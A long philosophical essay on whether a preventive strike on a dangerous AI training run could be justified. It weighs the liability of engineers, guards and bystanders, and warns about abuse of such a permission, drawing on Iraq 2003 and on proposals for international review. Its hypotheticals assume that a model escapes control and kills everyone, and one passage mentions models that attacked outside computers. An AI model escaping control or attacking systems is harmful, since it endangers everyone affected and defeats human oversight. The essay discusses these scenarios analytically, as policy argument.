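Adding up all the harms of a strike hides the difference between people who are liable to harm and people who aren't. McMahan's *Proportionate Defense* sets a separate limit for each group. Narrow proportionality limits how much harm you may do to people who are liable. If you can stop someone from pinching you viciously only by killing him, you have to put up with the pinch, because pinching doesn't make him liable to be killed. Wide proportionality, which covers harm to everyone else, is much stricter. You may kill a man to stop him from torturing somebody, even if death is worse than the torture, but you may not kill a passer-by to stop it.

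McMahan writes in *Proportionality and Time* that the most harm a person can be liable to usually depends on the wrong he would otherwise be responsible for and on how responsible he is. When the wrong is human extinction, that limit is presumably very high for anyone who bears much responsibility.

Liability also depends on what else the defender could do. McMahan thinks a man who charges at you with a meat cleaver is liable to death if you have only a flamethrower, but only to a bullet in the leg if you also have a pistol and shoot well. In the same way, an engineer isn't liable to be killed by a missile if a cyberattack would stop the run just as reliably. Someone arguing for the strike therefore can't settle who is liable without considering whether the strike is necessary.

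### An engineer who thinks the run is safe

Suppose an engineer is keeping a large training run going overnight. She has read the safety tests and believes, with good reason, that the run is safe. She is wrong, and next week the model will escape and kill everyone. A missile aimed at the chips would also kill her. Philosophers disagree about whether killing her in this way would wrong her.

*The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan 2005) bases liability on moral responsibility for a threat of unjust harm. Its main example is a conscientious driver who looks after his car and drives carefully. A freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. McMahan concludes that the driver is liable, though not to blame, because he chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others, and the pedestrian imposed no such risk on him.

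If a villain secretly wires a man's phone to a bomb, the man is not liable on this account, even if he is about to press the button, because he could not have foreseen that an ordinary call would hurt anyone. The engineer is more like the driver, since anyone who trains large models in 2026 has heard that they may be dangerous. Someone who trained a small photo-sorting program fifteen years ago was more like the man with the phone.

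The engineer might reply that the model will do the killing, not her. McMahan agrees that a murderer's mother isn't liable for having given birth to him. But he thinks an official who supplied bad legal arguments for a policy of torture can be liable, even though someone else carries it out. Like the mother, the engineer brings a killer into the world, but her work also shapes how it behaves, which puts her closer to the official.

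Her hope that the model would cure cancer would not exempt her either. McMahan says the same of an ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control. He sees no principled place to draw the line between the ambulance driver and someone taking a sick dog to the vet, though many people would like to exempt the ambulance driver.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson holds a harsher view. In one of her examples, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff, and the man will crush the person lying below unless that person kills him first. Thomson thinks the killing is permissible because the falling man would otherwise violate a right. *In defense of no one* (Bowen, 2025) quotes her as saying that such people therefore "lack rights that you not kill them." On this view, it wouldn't matter if the engineer's employer had completely deceived her.

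Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because a falling man seems no more able to violate rights than a falling boulder. Jonathan Quong made this point in an interview with the Carnegie Council. He still thinks the person below may defend herself, but because people have a special permission to protect themselves, not because the falling man has forfeited anything.

For people who do act, Quong asks whether they treat others as lacking rights that those others actually have. The conscientious driver doesn't, because driving carefully is permissible even though every pedestrian has a full set of rights. Quong therefore doesn't consider him liable. Lang (2022), in *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account*, discusses the Mistaken Attacker, who has very good but misleading evidence that another person is a deadly threat. He is blameless, but if he attacks he is still liable, because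 he treats his victim as someone with no right against the attack.

On Quong's account, the engineer seems to keep her protection against force if the evidence shows that the risk from the run is tiny, even though she is about to help end the world. If the evidence points to a serious risk, sincerely believing that the run is safe does not preserve that protection.

The Mistaken Attacker resembles the attacking government more than the engineer. Suppose spies report, convincingly but wrongly, that a harmless run is about to produce a catastrophically dangerous AI, and the government sends bombers. The government is treating the people in the building as if they had lost their right to life, though they haven't. On Quong's account, the bomber crews would be liable to defensive force.

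The sincere engineer is not liable under accounts that require culpability. McMahan attributes one such account to the legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, who thinks a culpable attempt is enough for liability even if it poses no danger, as when a would-be murderer doesn't know his gun is empty. An engineer who had hidden an alarming test result might therefore be liable even if her model would have harmed nobody.

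Of these accounts, McMahan's and Thomson's most clearly support the claim that the sincere engineer is liable. But McMahan says that most people's intuitions about the conscientious driver are too weak to test a theory against, which makes the case a poor basis for a policy of killing people. On his account, liability also depends on whether the run is actually dangerous, which a government can't know in advance. If the run is safe, the engineer threatens nobody and isn't liable, however good the attacker's evidence was.

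### A gambler, a guard, a patient and a taxpayer

Now suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the run will kill everyone, and carries on because the pay is good. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan describes a man who is considering murder and raises his victim's risk of death from almost nothing to 10 per cent. McMahan asks why the innocent person should have to bear that risk if this is the only chance to stop the man. The engineer is imposing the same risk on billions of people, and she would probably be liable on Quong's account and on accounts that require culpability.

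One difficulty is that the 10 per cent is only her estimate. A man who thinks seriously about murder really does make it more likely, but the model may be one that would never have hurt anybody. McMahan holds that creating a risk does not make someone liable if no actual threat results. On his account, if the model is harmless, she is reckless but not liable.

Her motive could also affect whether she is liable. Some people work on dangerous projects because they expect their replacements to be more careless, and others in the building may be there to test whether the model is safe. If they really are reducing the danger, it's hard to see how they could be liable for it.

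She might say instead that she is one of a thousand employees, so her contribution hardly matters. McMahan imagines a thousand people who each press a button that causes the same victim a barely noticeable pain, so that together they torture him. He tentatively thinks none of them is liable to be killed, because each does so little. But a thousandth of the deaths in a human extinction is about eight million, so the same excuse doesn't help the engineer much.

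The night guard has a much better claim to protection. He may not know what the chips are doing, and he would do the same job at a furniture warehouse. If he does know, he bears a little responsibility, because he keeps out saboteurs who might have stopped the run without killing anyone. That might make him liable to being tied up overnight, but not to being killed.

McMahan allows a combined justification in such cases. The guard's liability justifies a small part of the harm, and the attacker must justify the rest as the lesser evil. McMahan isn't sure whether extra harm to someone slightly liable counts for less than the same harm to someone wholly innocent. He finds the idea disturbing because it would make killing civilians in wartime easier to justify.

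He also thinks that when one of two people responsible for a danger must suffer, it should be the more responsible one. A missile strike breaks this rule because it kills the guard at the site and spares the chief executive who ordered the run.

A hospital may keep its records and run its software in the same data centre as an AI training run. Its patients aren't liable to be harmed, even if the owner put the hospital's servers next to the training chips to discourage an attack. In an example of McMahan's, a pilot sees a few civilian hostages among hundreds of enemy troops. When he circles back, the troops have dressed the hostages in uniform. The pilot may still bomb if the target is important enough, but he must give the hostages' lives as much weight as before. Likewise, using the hospital's servers to deter an attack makes the owner more guilty without reducing the patients' protection.

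Taxpayers in the host state usually have even less to do with the danger than the guard does. McMahan thinks that many citizens of a state fighting an unjust war are very slightly responsible for it, and may be liable to small harms such as those from economic sanctions. If limits on chip sales made phones more expensive, a taxpayer whose government subsidised the run would have little to complain about. But most training runs are private, so a taxpayer's connection to one is usually weaker than that of a citizen who pays for an invading army, and it is far too weak to make her liable to be killed in a retaliatory war.

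### Soldiers without orders

Preventive wars usually kill people who haven't yet done anything wrong. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan regards this as a central objection to such wars. He imagines a five-year-old with a rare set of genes that makes him more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer. Perhaps society may lock him up, but doing so would wrong him, and society would owe him compensation, because he has committed no offence. Soldiers painting their barracks while their leaders secretly plan an invasion are in much the same position.

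McMahan later thought that such soldiers can be liable after all. He lists three conditions: they chose to join the military, they would fight if ordered to, and their government will soon order them to fight an unjust war unless somebody prevents it. He doesn't require them to know about the plan. They took the risk of being in this position when they enlisted, and almost all soldiers obey an order to fight.

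The engineer has already gone further than these soldiers, who must still decide to obey, because she is running the process that creates the danger. She would be more like a soldier waiting for orders only if the catastrophe still depended on a later decision, such as connecting the model to the outside world. A builder laying the foundations of a data centre has done less than either. He is closer to the schoolchildren in a country with conscription, whom McMahan considers not liable because they haven't yet made any relevant choice.

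In other respects the soldiers have less right to complain than the engineer, who took a civilian job and doesn't want anyone to die. The soldiers joined an organisation that exists to use violence, and they will be trying to kill people.

An attacker would also find it harder to show that the engineer is liable. McMahan thinks spies might discover a secret plan for war, and that history and psychology show how soldiers respond to orders. But a spy who copied all the company's documents might still not learn whether its model would kill anybody, because the company might not know.

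A ban on large training runs would strengthen the attacker's case. McMahan thinks an earlier offence can make a country liable to preventive force if the offence helps to cause the future threat and is evidence of that threat. If Iraq had possessed forbidden weapons in 2003, that might have been such an offence. A secret training run that broke a treaty could be another, at least for the people who knew they were breaking it, but the guard might never have heard of the treaty.

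### How much greater the averted harm must be

A defender of the strike could concede that nobody in the building is liable and rely entirely on the lesser-evil justification. McMahan doesn't specify exactly how far the harm prevented must exceed the harm caused, but he sets a stricter standard for harming people as a means than for harming them as a side effect. A missile aimed at the chips kills the engineers as a side effect. But if a government timed the attack for the day shift because skilled engineers are harder to replace than chips, it would be using their deaths as a means.

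The threat in a preventive war is speculative, so McMahan discounts it for uncertainty before comparing it with the deaths the war will almost certainly cause. He concludes that only a harm of "near-apocalyptic" size could pass this test, and that preventive war is therefore seldom if ever justified on this basis. Extinction is one of the few harms large enough. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a strike with no risk of war could pass even a very demanding threshold, so whether the engineers were liable would hardly matter.

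With a 1 per cent risk of a war that kills a billion people, the worked example failed even at a ratio of two to one. Proving that everyone at the site was liable wouldn't change that, because it would remove only 200 of about ten million expected deaths from the count. So when both countries have nuclear weapons, whether the fourth premise holds depends much less on the engineers than on everyone else who might die.

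Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, treats the liability and lesser-evil justifications as two kinds of proportionality that draw on the same considerations. But someone who is liable has no complaint, while someone killed as the lesser evil has suffered a wrong, even if a justified one, and McMahan thinks compensation is due. A government that defended its strike as the lesser evil should expect to pay the guard's family and the hospital.

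The victims may also be entitled to fight back. McMahan describes a pilot in a just war who is about to bomb a military site, knowing that the blast will kill civilians just across the border in a neutral country. The civilians have an anti-aircraft gun, and McMahan thinks that the pilot is permitted to drop the bomb and that they are permitted to shoot him down. If so, the night guard could be justified in firing at a plane whose crew was justified in bombing him. McMahan mentions one possible exception, for a mission so important that the civilians have a duty to sacrifice themselves, and preventing human extinction would qualify if anything does.

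### Whether a strike protects the people it kills

The guard, the patients and the taxpayer would all die in the catastrophe too, so a defender might argue that the strike serves their interests. McMahan (2018) generally rejects killing an innocent bystander to save someone else, but he leaves room for this kind of argument by making a possible exception if the bystander would unavoidably die soon anyway.

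This exception would cover the guard only if the catastrophe was close and otherwise certain. In the worked example, the strike reduces his risk of dying in an extinction by 0.2 percentage points, but a direct hit makes his death almost certain, so he is far worse off. If the attack also carries a 1 per cent risk of a war that would kill half the people in a nearby city, each resident is exposed to a 0.5 per cent risk of death to avoid a 0.2 per cent risk. The strike might well benefit someone in a distant neutral country that the war would barely affect, but that wouldn't compensate the guard or the residents.

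The argument works better for small harms. McMahan accepts that a benefit can offset a harm to the same person. A customer who loses her holiday photographs in the attack, but lives too far away to be endangered by a war, is better off overall if her risk of death falls by even 0.2 percentage points.

She still hasn't agreed to the exchange, and neither has anyone else. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would probably have agreed, but not on a conscious adult who refuses, even if the operation would save his life. Some of the people near the data centre would surely refuse if asked, because they think the run is safe or would rather accept the risk. The attacker can reply that a refusal shouldn't leave everyone else in danger. That's reasonable, but it is the lesser-evil justification again, not a claim about what is good for the person who refused.

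Perhaps everyone would have agreed to a general rule allowing strikes if asked before they knew who would be inside the building. McMahan rejects a similar justification for treating all soldiers as legitimate targets in war, partly because it makes a person's moral status depend on what would be useful to other people.

A state could also announce its policy in advance, as Yudkowsky wants, and argue that anyone who then takes a job at a forbidden data centre has accepted the risk. This argument is somewhat plausible for an engineer with other job offers, but a warning can't create a right to attack. If a gunman announces that he will shoot anyone who enters the park, people who walk there haven't agreed to be shot.

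### An empty building

If the attacker gives a day's notice and everyone leaves, the strike kills nobody directly, and most of the objections based on liability no longer apply. It is also much easier to show that someone is liable to lose property than to lose her life, so a company that knowingly took a serious risk with everyone's safety has little ground to object if its chips are destroyed.

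McMahan relies partly on this point when he defends the bombing of Osirak as probably legitimate prevention. He writes that Israel attacked on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away, and caused no casualties. But the raid killed eleven people, which shows how easily an attacker can be wrong about who is inside.

Some people may also stay in the building after a warning. An engineer who stays to keep the run going has chosen again to continue the threat, which strengthens the case for her liability. This reasoning doesn't apply to a guard who cannot leave because the employer has locked the doors.

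Striking an empty building isn't harmless, either. McMahan counts the loss of an unoccupied warehouse in wide proportionality when its owner isn't liable. The hospital's patients still lose the use of the building's computers, even if no patient is nearby.

The host state also keeps its rights over its territory. The legal ban on force covers strikes on empty buildings too, and the moral reason for this goes beyond the risk of casualties. People govern their country partly by deciding, through its laws and regulators, which activities are too dangerous to allow. A foreign strike takes that decision away from them, even if it hurts none of them.

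That right does not permit a state to let a factory poison a river that flows into the next country, or to let a company risk foreigners' lives. But pollution is visible, while the danger from a training run is a matter of judgment, and the host government may disagree with the attacker in good faith. The government has a strong claim that others should respect its decision if it has examined the run and shared what it found, and a much weaker one if it has turned inspectors away.

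## How the argument could be abused, and whether rules could prevent it

A government that turns inspectors away from a data centre may be hiding a dangerous model, or it may be protecting trade secrets. A foreign government considering an attack has to judge which is true, and it will often be a rival that would gain from the attack. The fifth premise of the anticipated-harm argument is that a rule letting states act on such judgments would not do more harm than good. That premise could be false even if a particular strike would be justified. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the best-documented example of a government getting such a judgment wrong.

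### The case for invading Iraq

In September 2002, a year after the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush's administration published a new National Security Strategy. In a passage that McMahan quotes, the administration argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would attack without warning, so the United States could no longer wait for visible preparations such as an army mobilising. "The greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction," it wrote, and the stronger the case for acting early, even without knowing when or where the enemy would attack. Defenders of a strike on a training run reason in much the same way. Bush had seemed to go even further in a speech at West Point that June. According to *Self-Defense in an Imperfect World* (2003), he appeared willing to treat a potential enemy's mere possession of weapons of mass destruction as grounds for war.

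The administration said it was adapting the idea of an imminent threat, but McMahan thinks it was discarding it. Vice-President Dick Cheney more or less confirmed this in October 2003, when he scoffed at people who thought the United States should have waited until the threat from Iraq was imminent.

In private, Cheney had already adopted a very loose standard, according to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001, officials briefed Cheney about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

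This doctrine treats a 1 per cent risk as a certainty, so anyone who weighs expected harm must reject it for counting the risk a hundred times too much. In the worked example, the run carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a strike with a one-in-five chance of removing that risk was not worth a 5 per cent risk of a very large nuclear war. If the attacker treats the catastrophe as certain, the same strike lowers its probability by 20 percentage points and is easily justified. A consistent official would also have to treat a small risk of nuclear war as certain, but a frightened government will probably apply the doctrine only to the danger it already fears.

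The public case for invading Iraq relied on intelligence that outsiders could not check. In October 2002, American agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed with the nuclear finding. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His main source was an Iraqi defector in Germany whom the CIA had not interviewed and who later admitted making the story up.

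UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

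The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, then searched the country and found only some old chemical munitions. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and let its nuclear programme decay, though it thought Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the war and the years of fighting that followed.

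People still dispute how far the government was mistaken and how far it was dishonest. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been dead wrong in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. Luban thinks American leaders also used the weapons argument in bad faith. Either explanation weakens the fifth premise. If the leaders were sincere, a government with the world's largest intelligence budget was wrong about whether physical stockpiles existed. If they were dishonest, secrecy made it much easier for them to mislead people.

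The United States also had an impartial check, since the inspectors were in Iraq and wanted more time. But it accepted no rule that required it to wait for their findings.

The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that the failure to find weapons in Iraq and the chaos after the invasion would make it almost impossible to win support for another preventive war. Twenty years later, the United States bombed Iran, so embarrassment over one false alarm doesn't seem to prevent further attacks for long.

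The comparison with AI is imperfect. In Iraq, the dispute was about whether certain weapons existed, and finding a warehouse full of nerve gas would have settled it. A large data centre is visible from space, and the dispute is about what the model inside it would do. Settling that dispute depends less on spying than on science, much of which is public. If a government claimed to fear loss of control but hid its evidence from a rival in equal danger, we should suspect that it feared something else.

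In one respect, though, AI would make abuse easier, because false claims would be harder to disprove. It took about eighteen months to establish that the claims about Iraq were false. If a government bombed a harmless training run, nobody could prove from the ruins of the data centre that the run wouldn't have caused a catastrophe, so the government could go on claiming that it had prevented one.

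### A permission that too many states could use

Luban asks what would happen if the UN's rules let any state attack whenever fighting now would be better than waiting until its enemy was about to strike. Even the hawkish Henry Kissinger had warned before the Iraq war that such a principle would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other. Luban adds that it would have justified a first strike by either Cold War superpower that saw a good opportunity. When he was writing, it would also have applied to North Korea and Japan, Ethiopia and Eritrea, and Israel and Syria.

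The permission to use force would apply when people's judgment is least reliable. Reasonable people disagree about how dangerous a rival is, and people facing very high stakes seldom think clearly. The rival's own leaders may not know what they will do in a few years. Once a war has started, nobody can find out whether the original guess was right.

Luban also thinks the permission would make rivals more dangerous to each other. If India may attack Pakistan based on an estimate that Pakistan can't predict, Pakistan has a new reason to fear India and therefore to attack first. He borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, of a man who may have to shoot his rival in self-defence to stop the rival from shooting him in self-defence. In Rodin's conspiracy paradox, a state becomes a target by announcing a policy and drawing up plans, but here the general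 permission is enough to make it one. Luban considers these objections stronger than the worry that governments will lie, because they would apply even if every government were honest.

A supporter of preventive war can ask how many wars would be too many, since a few small wars now might prevent an enormous one later, as people often say about stopping Hitler in the 1930s. A state might also decide not to start a dangerous project if it expected an attack. Luban replies that we can't test this by experiment and have only history to go on. States that went to war whenever it seemed to suit them devastated Europe in the twentieth century. However, those states were mostly trying to conquer their neighbours, so their record is weaker evidence about a permission limited to preventing extinction.

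It is hard to keep a permission that narrow, though. Luban would let only the threatened state fight a preventive war. He thinks any new Iraqi weapons would have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel, so they would not have given the United States a right to invade. If the threat is loss of control over an AI, this restriction would exclude no state, because all 193 members of the UN could say they were threatened.

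He also explains why he leaves out dangers that nobody intends. To the victim, death from a factory's toxic waste is no better than death from a terrorist's bomb. A rule based only on the size and probability of the harm would therefore make a state a legitimate target for knowingly emitting large amounts of greenhouse gas. The anticipated-harm argument seems to lead to such a rule. Its defenders can answer that climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone. But nine countries have nuclear arsenals, which might meet a test based on extinction about as well as a training run does.

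Another difficulty is that small yearly risks add up to a high probability over time. Luban considers replacing the requirement of imminence with a threshold, such as an 80 per cent chance of attack. If the chance of an attack is p each year, the chance of at least one in N years is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. At 10 per cent a year, this passes 80 per cent after a little over fifteen years, even though the rival probably has no plan to attack. Luban concludes that this cumulative probability can't justify a war by itself, and that the state striking first needs facts about the rival's history, policies and likely intentions.

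Many published estimates of catastrophe from AI are totals across many years and all the world's developers. A 10 per cent chance by 2100 amounts to about 0.14 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly, and each developer accounts for only part of that. A rule that let states act on the total would permit a strike on almost any developer.

A rough calculation suggests how much abuse would outweigh the benefits of permitting strikes. Suppose a run has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and a well-founded strike has a one-in-five chance of preventing it. The strike lowers the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points. If it also carries a 1 per cent risk of a war that kills a billion people, a reduction of only about 0.12 points would offset the expected deaths from war. Permitting strikes would then save more lives than it took, on average, even if it led to fifteen useless strikes,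 each with the same risk of war, for every well-founded one. But if each strike carried a 5 per cent risk of a war that killed five billion people, the expected deaths would exceed the lives saved even if nobody abused the permission.

Few states could bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, so fifteen false alarms may seem like a lot. But governments might also use the permission to use force against other targets, and the calculation leaves out what frightened states would do to protect themselves.

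### How the standard could widen

In *The Slippery Slope to Preventive War* (2003), the American political scientist Neta Crawford explains how governments can stretch a narrow permission to strike first. She accepts such strikes under four conditions. The state must be defending its people's lives and health, not its interests in general. It must have strong evidence that an attack is coming within days or weeks. The strike must be likely to reduce the threat, and there must be no other measure likely to work in time.

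On the first condition, Crawford points out that self-defence depends on what a state regards as its "self". The Pentagon's 2001 defence review listed "access to key markets and strategic resources" among America's enduring interests, and aimed to maintain American pre-eminence. A government that treats its pre-eminence as part of itself can call almost any rival's success a threat. It could use a Chinese lead in AI to justify force even if the Chinese system was safe. Frelinger and Mueller warn that the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is already driving a dangerous race.

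In Luban's extreme example, if a threat to prosperity were enough to justify force, Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor, because the American navy could cut Japan off from raw materials its economy needed. American limits on chip sales give Beijing a broadly similar grievance.

Crawford warns that fear has no natural limit. A government that has suffered a surprise attack may see small threats as large ones, and may never feel that the danger has passed. If it also treats missing evidence as a sign of good concealment, it can justify attacking almost anyone. She adds that secrecy doesn't prove hostile intent, since a state may be quietly preparing to defend itself. AI companies have other reasons for secrecy, such as keeping competitors from copying their methods. If a government treats secrecy as a sign of guilt and threatens to bomb data centres, it gives their owners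 another reason to be secretive.

The proposals for AI already set different standards. Yudkowsky would act against a possible superintelligence, while CNAS is concerned with AGI, so an official who wanted a looser standard could pick one from an existing proposal.

Crawford accepts that the standard can also be so strict that a state can't act until it is too late. She would require aggressive intent together with the capacity and plans to do immediate harm. This protects well against abuse, but like Walzer's condition about intent, it would also forbid stopping a run that really was about to cause a loss of control.

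### Washington and Beijing

Suppose that in 2028 a company in Texas is letting its AI systems design their successors with almost no human supervision, and American spies report that a Chinese company is doing much the same. American officials fear that the Chinese company will lose control. Chinese officials say the company's tests show no danger, and they refuse to admit American inspectors.

If the argument justifies an American strike on the Chinese site, it also justifies a Chinese strike on the one in Texas. In 2026, China would have had the better public evidence for a strike, because the models known to have attacked outside computers were American. TechRadar also asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI.

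McMahan describes a similar problem with the case for invading Iraq. The Bush administration relied mainly on claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars, and had threatened the United States. Critics pointed out that the United States also had such weapons, had fought such wars, and was threatening Iraq. Yet nobody in the administration thought this gave Iraq a right to attack. The administration could have replied that only unjust threats count, but McMahan observes that most people in most countries believe their own country's threats are just, so governments would regularly misapply even a good rule.

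An American might argue that the company in Texas tests its models more carefully than the other company or is more open about failures. That difference would matter, but then the rule should be about testing and openness, and outside inspectors should be free to apply it in Texas. A rule that let only democracies strike would do much less to prevent loss of control, because a model built in a democracy can escape too.

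Both governments would be tempted to exaggerate, and they could do so without lying by choosing whichever expert estimate suited them. Each might also want to strike before the other moved its chips underground. Still, the incentive to strike first is weaker than in the nuclear standoff that Schelling studied, where a surprise attack on missile silos might prevent retaliation. An attack on a data centre would leave the victim's missiles untouched. Both sides would more likely hurry, hide their work and spend less time on safety.

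A government could show that it was sincere by stopping its own dangerous runs first. If it feared loss of control, it should fear those runs too, but if it mainly wanted to win the race, it would be very reluctant to stop them. A sensible rule would therefore forbid a state from attacking any kind of training it allows at home, a condition that neither government could have met in 2026.

### Whether governments care about the rule

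One could reply that none of this matters, because governments go to war when they want to. *Striking First* (2003) says its author knows of no case in which international law stopped a government from starting a war it had decided on. According to Philocrites' blog post *Precedent Bush* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh made a related point when the Iraq war began. He listed five factors that would have to be present before another government followed Bush's example, and concluded that precedents don't usually work that way between states.

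Luban thinks we should judge a moral rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He doesn't assume perfect obedience, because then the best rule would probably be pacifism. His test is a reasonable way to choose between rules, but the fifth premise is partly a prediction about real governments, and Volokh's doubts are relevant to that prediction.

A precedent probably serves more as an excuse than as a motive. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he invoked Article 51 of the UN Charter and cited the American invasion of Iraq. Russia would presumably have attacked anyway. But a plausible excuse makes it easier for other governments to stay neutral, which reduces the consequences for the attacker. So a general permission would probably do real harm, though less than Luban's list of rivals might suggest, since most of those rivals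 have good military reasons not to attack each other.

### Review before and after a strike

Some writers want to keep a permission for preventive force but make it much harder to abuse. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, propose the following procedure:

1. A state that wants to attack makes a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council before attacking, and agrees to accept a later review.
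3. After the attack, an impartial body examines whether its claims were accurate and its force was proportionate.
4. The attacker faces penalties if the review goes against it. If the review instead shows that the attack's opponents were wrong, they face penalties.
5. If the Council blocks the attack, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own reviews before and after.

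The penalties are supposed to make governments more honest. A government that will lose something if its evidence is bad is more believable, just as a used-car dealer who offers a guarantee is more believable than one who only praises the car. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that powerful states deposit assets in advance, as in the settlement that ended the Iran hostage crisis in 1981, so that they can't refuse to pay. An attacker that had wrongly occupied a country would also lose much of its power to make decisions there. Under these rules, the United States would have faced both penalties after the invasion of Iraq. If the searchers had found large stockpiles of weapons, the governments that opposed the war could have faced penalties instead.

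In the 2028 dispute, China and the United States would each veto a strike by the other. The United States could then seek approval from the coalition of democracies, many of which would be its allies and customers of its AI companies. Several democracies opposed the invasion of Iraq, so these countries might still judge fairly. But China could hardly expect the same hearing if it wanted to strike a target in Texas, so it has little reason to accept the procedure.

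The later review would also work much less well than it would have in Iraq, because the strike would have destroyed the model that reviewers would need to examine. The penalty for wrongly blocking a strike couldn't be enforced in the case where it matters most, because if the model killed everyone, nobody would be left to punish the opponents who blocked the strike. Reviewers could still ask whether the attacker had good evidence at the time, had offered inspections, and had stopped similar work at home, but both governments would have to show them secrets that they would normally never share.

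Buchanan and Keohane recognise that a permanent member of the Council could veto the review's findings. They adapt an idea from the lawyer Thomas Franck and suggest that the Council agree beforehand to treat votes about the review as procedural. Procedural votes need nine of the Council's fifteen members, and no country can veto them. This is clever, but the United States and China would have to agree to it, and they could still ignore the result.

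The deposit also needs to be very large. A superpower that thought it was about to lose the race to superintelligence might willingly forfeit the cost of rebuilding a data centre. Chips might be a better deposit than money. A state that destroyed a rival's chips without good evidence would then have to give up as many of its own.

Banta (2018) criticises this kind of scheme more generally because it risks error and abuse and could erode other limits on force. Buchanan and Keohane's *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* considers how commitments that states make in advance could supplement the Security Council. Article XII of the draft treaty on superintelligence also depends on advance consent, although a government could still dispute whether the agreed conditions had been met.

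### Leaving the decision to the Security Council

In *Courage to fulfil our responsibilities*, Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, writes that he set up a panel of sixteen eminent people because he was convinced that the world's system of collective security needed a fundamental review. The panel's report, *A More Secure World* (2004), advised states with good evidence for preventive action to take their case to the Security Council. If the Council refused, the state would by definition have time to try other methods, such as negotiation and deterrence, and could ask again later. The panel thought it far too dangerous to let states decide alone, because allowing one state to do so would mean allowing every state to.

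The panel's reply is a good answer to Luban's worry about rivals who all claim the same right. But the last chance to stop a model may come long before it hurts anybody. A defender of force can fairly say that the reply assumes this case, the hardest one, won't arise.

The veto is a more obvious problem. The panel describes a bargain in which the strongest states received permanent seats and vetoes and were expected in return to use their power for the common good. It quotes President Truman's warning that "we must deny ourselves the license to do always as we please." In the 2028 dispute, the accuser and the accused would both help judge the case, and each could use its veto to protect its own companies.

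The veto has some merit. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared it to a fuse that stops the Security Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict. If China vetoed a strike on itself, the Council could not authorise an attack on a nuclear-armed state. That would probably be good unless the evidence of a coming catastrophe was extremely strong.

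In *What's Wrong With Preventive War?*, Kaufman (2005) also argues that preventive war needs the Council's authority, but would return the right to individual states if the Council proved wholly ineffective. A government that had just lost a vote would be tempted to claim that the Council was. One veto surely doesn't make the Council wholly ineffective, but if a permanent member can always block force against itself, the Council is permanently ineffective in disputes like the one between Washington and Beijing. Kaufman's exception would therefore either give the superpowers very wide freedom to attack or do nothing about the runs that people fear most.

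Brent Scowcroft, a panel member who had advised two American presidents on national security, told Americans that none of the panel's recommendations "would unduly constrain American freedom to act", according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *101 Steps Toward a More Secure World*. He may only have been trying to win support at home. But if he was right, the proposals would do little to stop abuse by the strongest country.

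The Council would be more useful against a dangerous run in a country that had no veto and no protector. The United States and China both have reason to fear losing control of AI, so they might agree to demand inspections there. Agreeing to limit each other is much harder. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign in June of an AI arms-control agreement between them, and the channel they announced in September doesn't limit training.

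### Force that people can avoid

Yudkowsky's answer in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) depends mainly on whether people can know the rule and avoid the force, and less on who reviews a strike. In his opening example, someone who persistently refuses to pay taxes may eventually face armed officers, but everybody can learn the rule, and the officers don't bother people who pay. He thinks most people are right to distinguish this from robbery. He wants force against AI development to be equally predictable, to apply everywhere, and to come only from states. His plan would keep the expensive chips needed for large AI models in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

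Yudkowsky imagines North Korea, which he says may have about fifty nuclear weapons, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. Diplomats would explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk.

In this example, the two superpowers accept the same limits they impose on North Korea. That removes the symmetry that makes the 2028 dispute so dangerous. Washington wouldn't be enforcing a law that applied to everyone if it bombed the Chinese site while the company in Texas carried on. So a reader could agree with Yudkowsky's essay and still oppose nearly every strike a government could have carried out in 2026.

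A predictable rule can still be abused. A superpower could announce that it would bomb any foreign data centre above a certain size while building larger ones itself. Other countries could avoid the bombing by obeying, but the rule would still be outrageous. Yudkowsky accepts that avoidable force can be unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest. Requiring the rule to apply everywhere does much more to prevent abuse than requiring it to be predictable.

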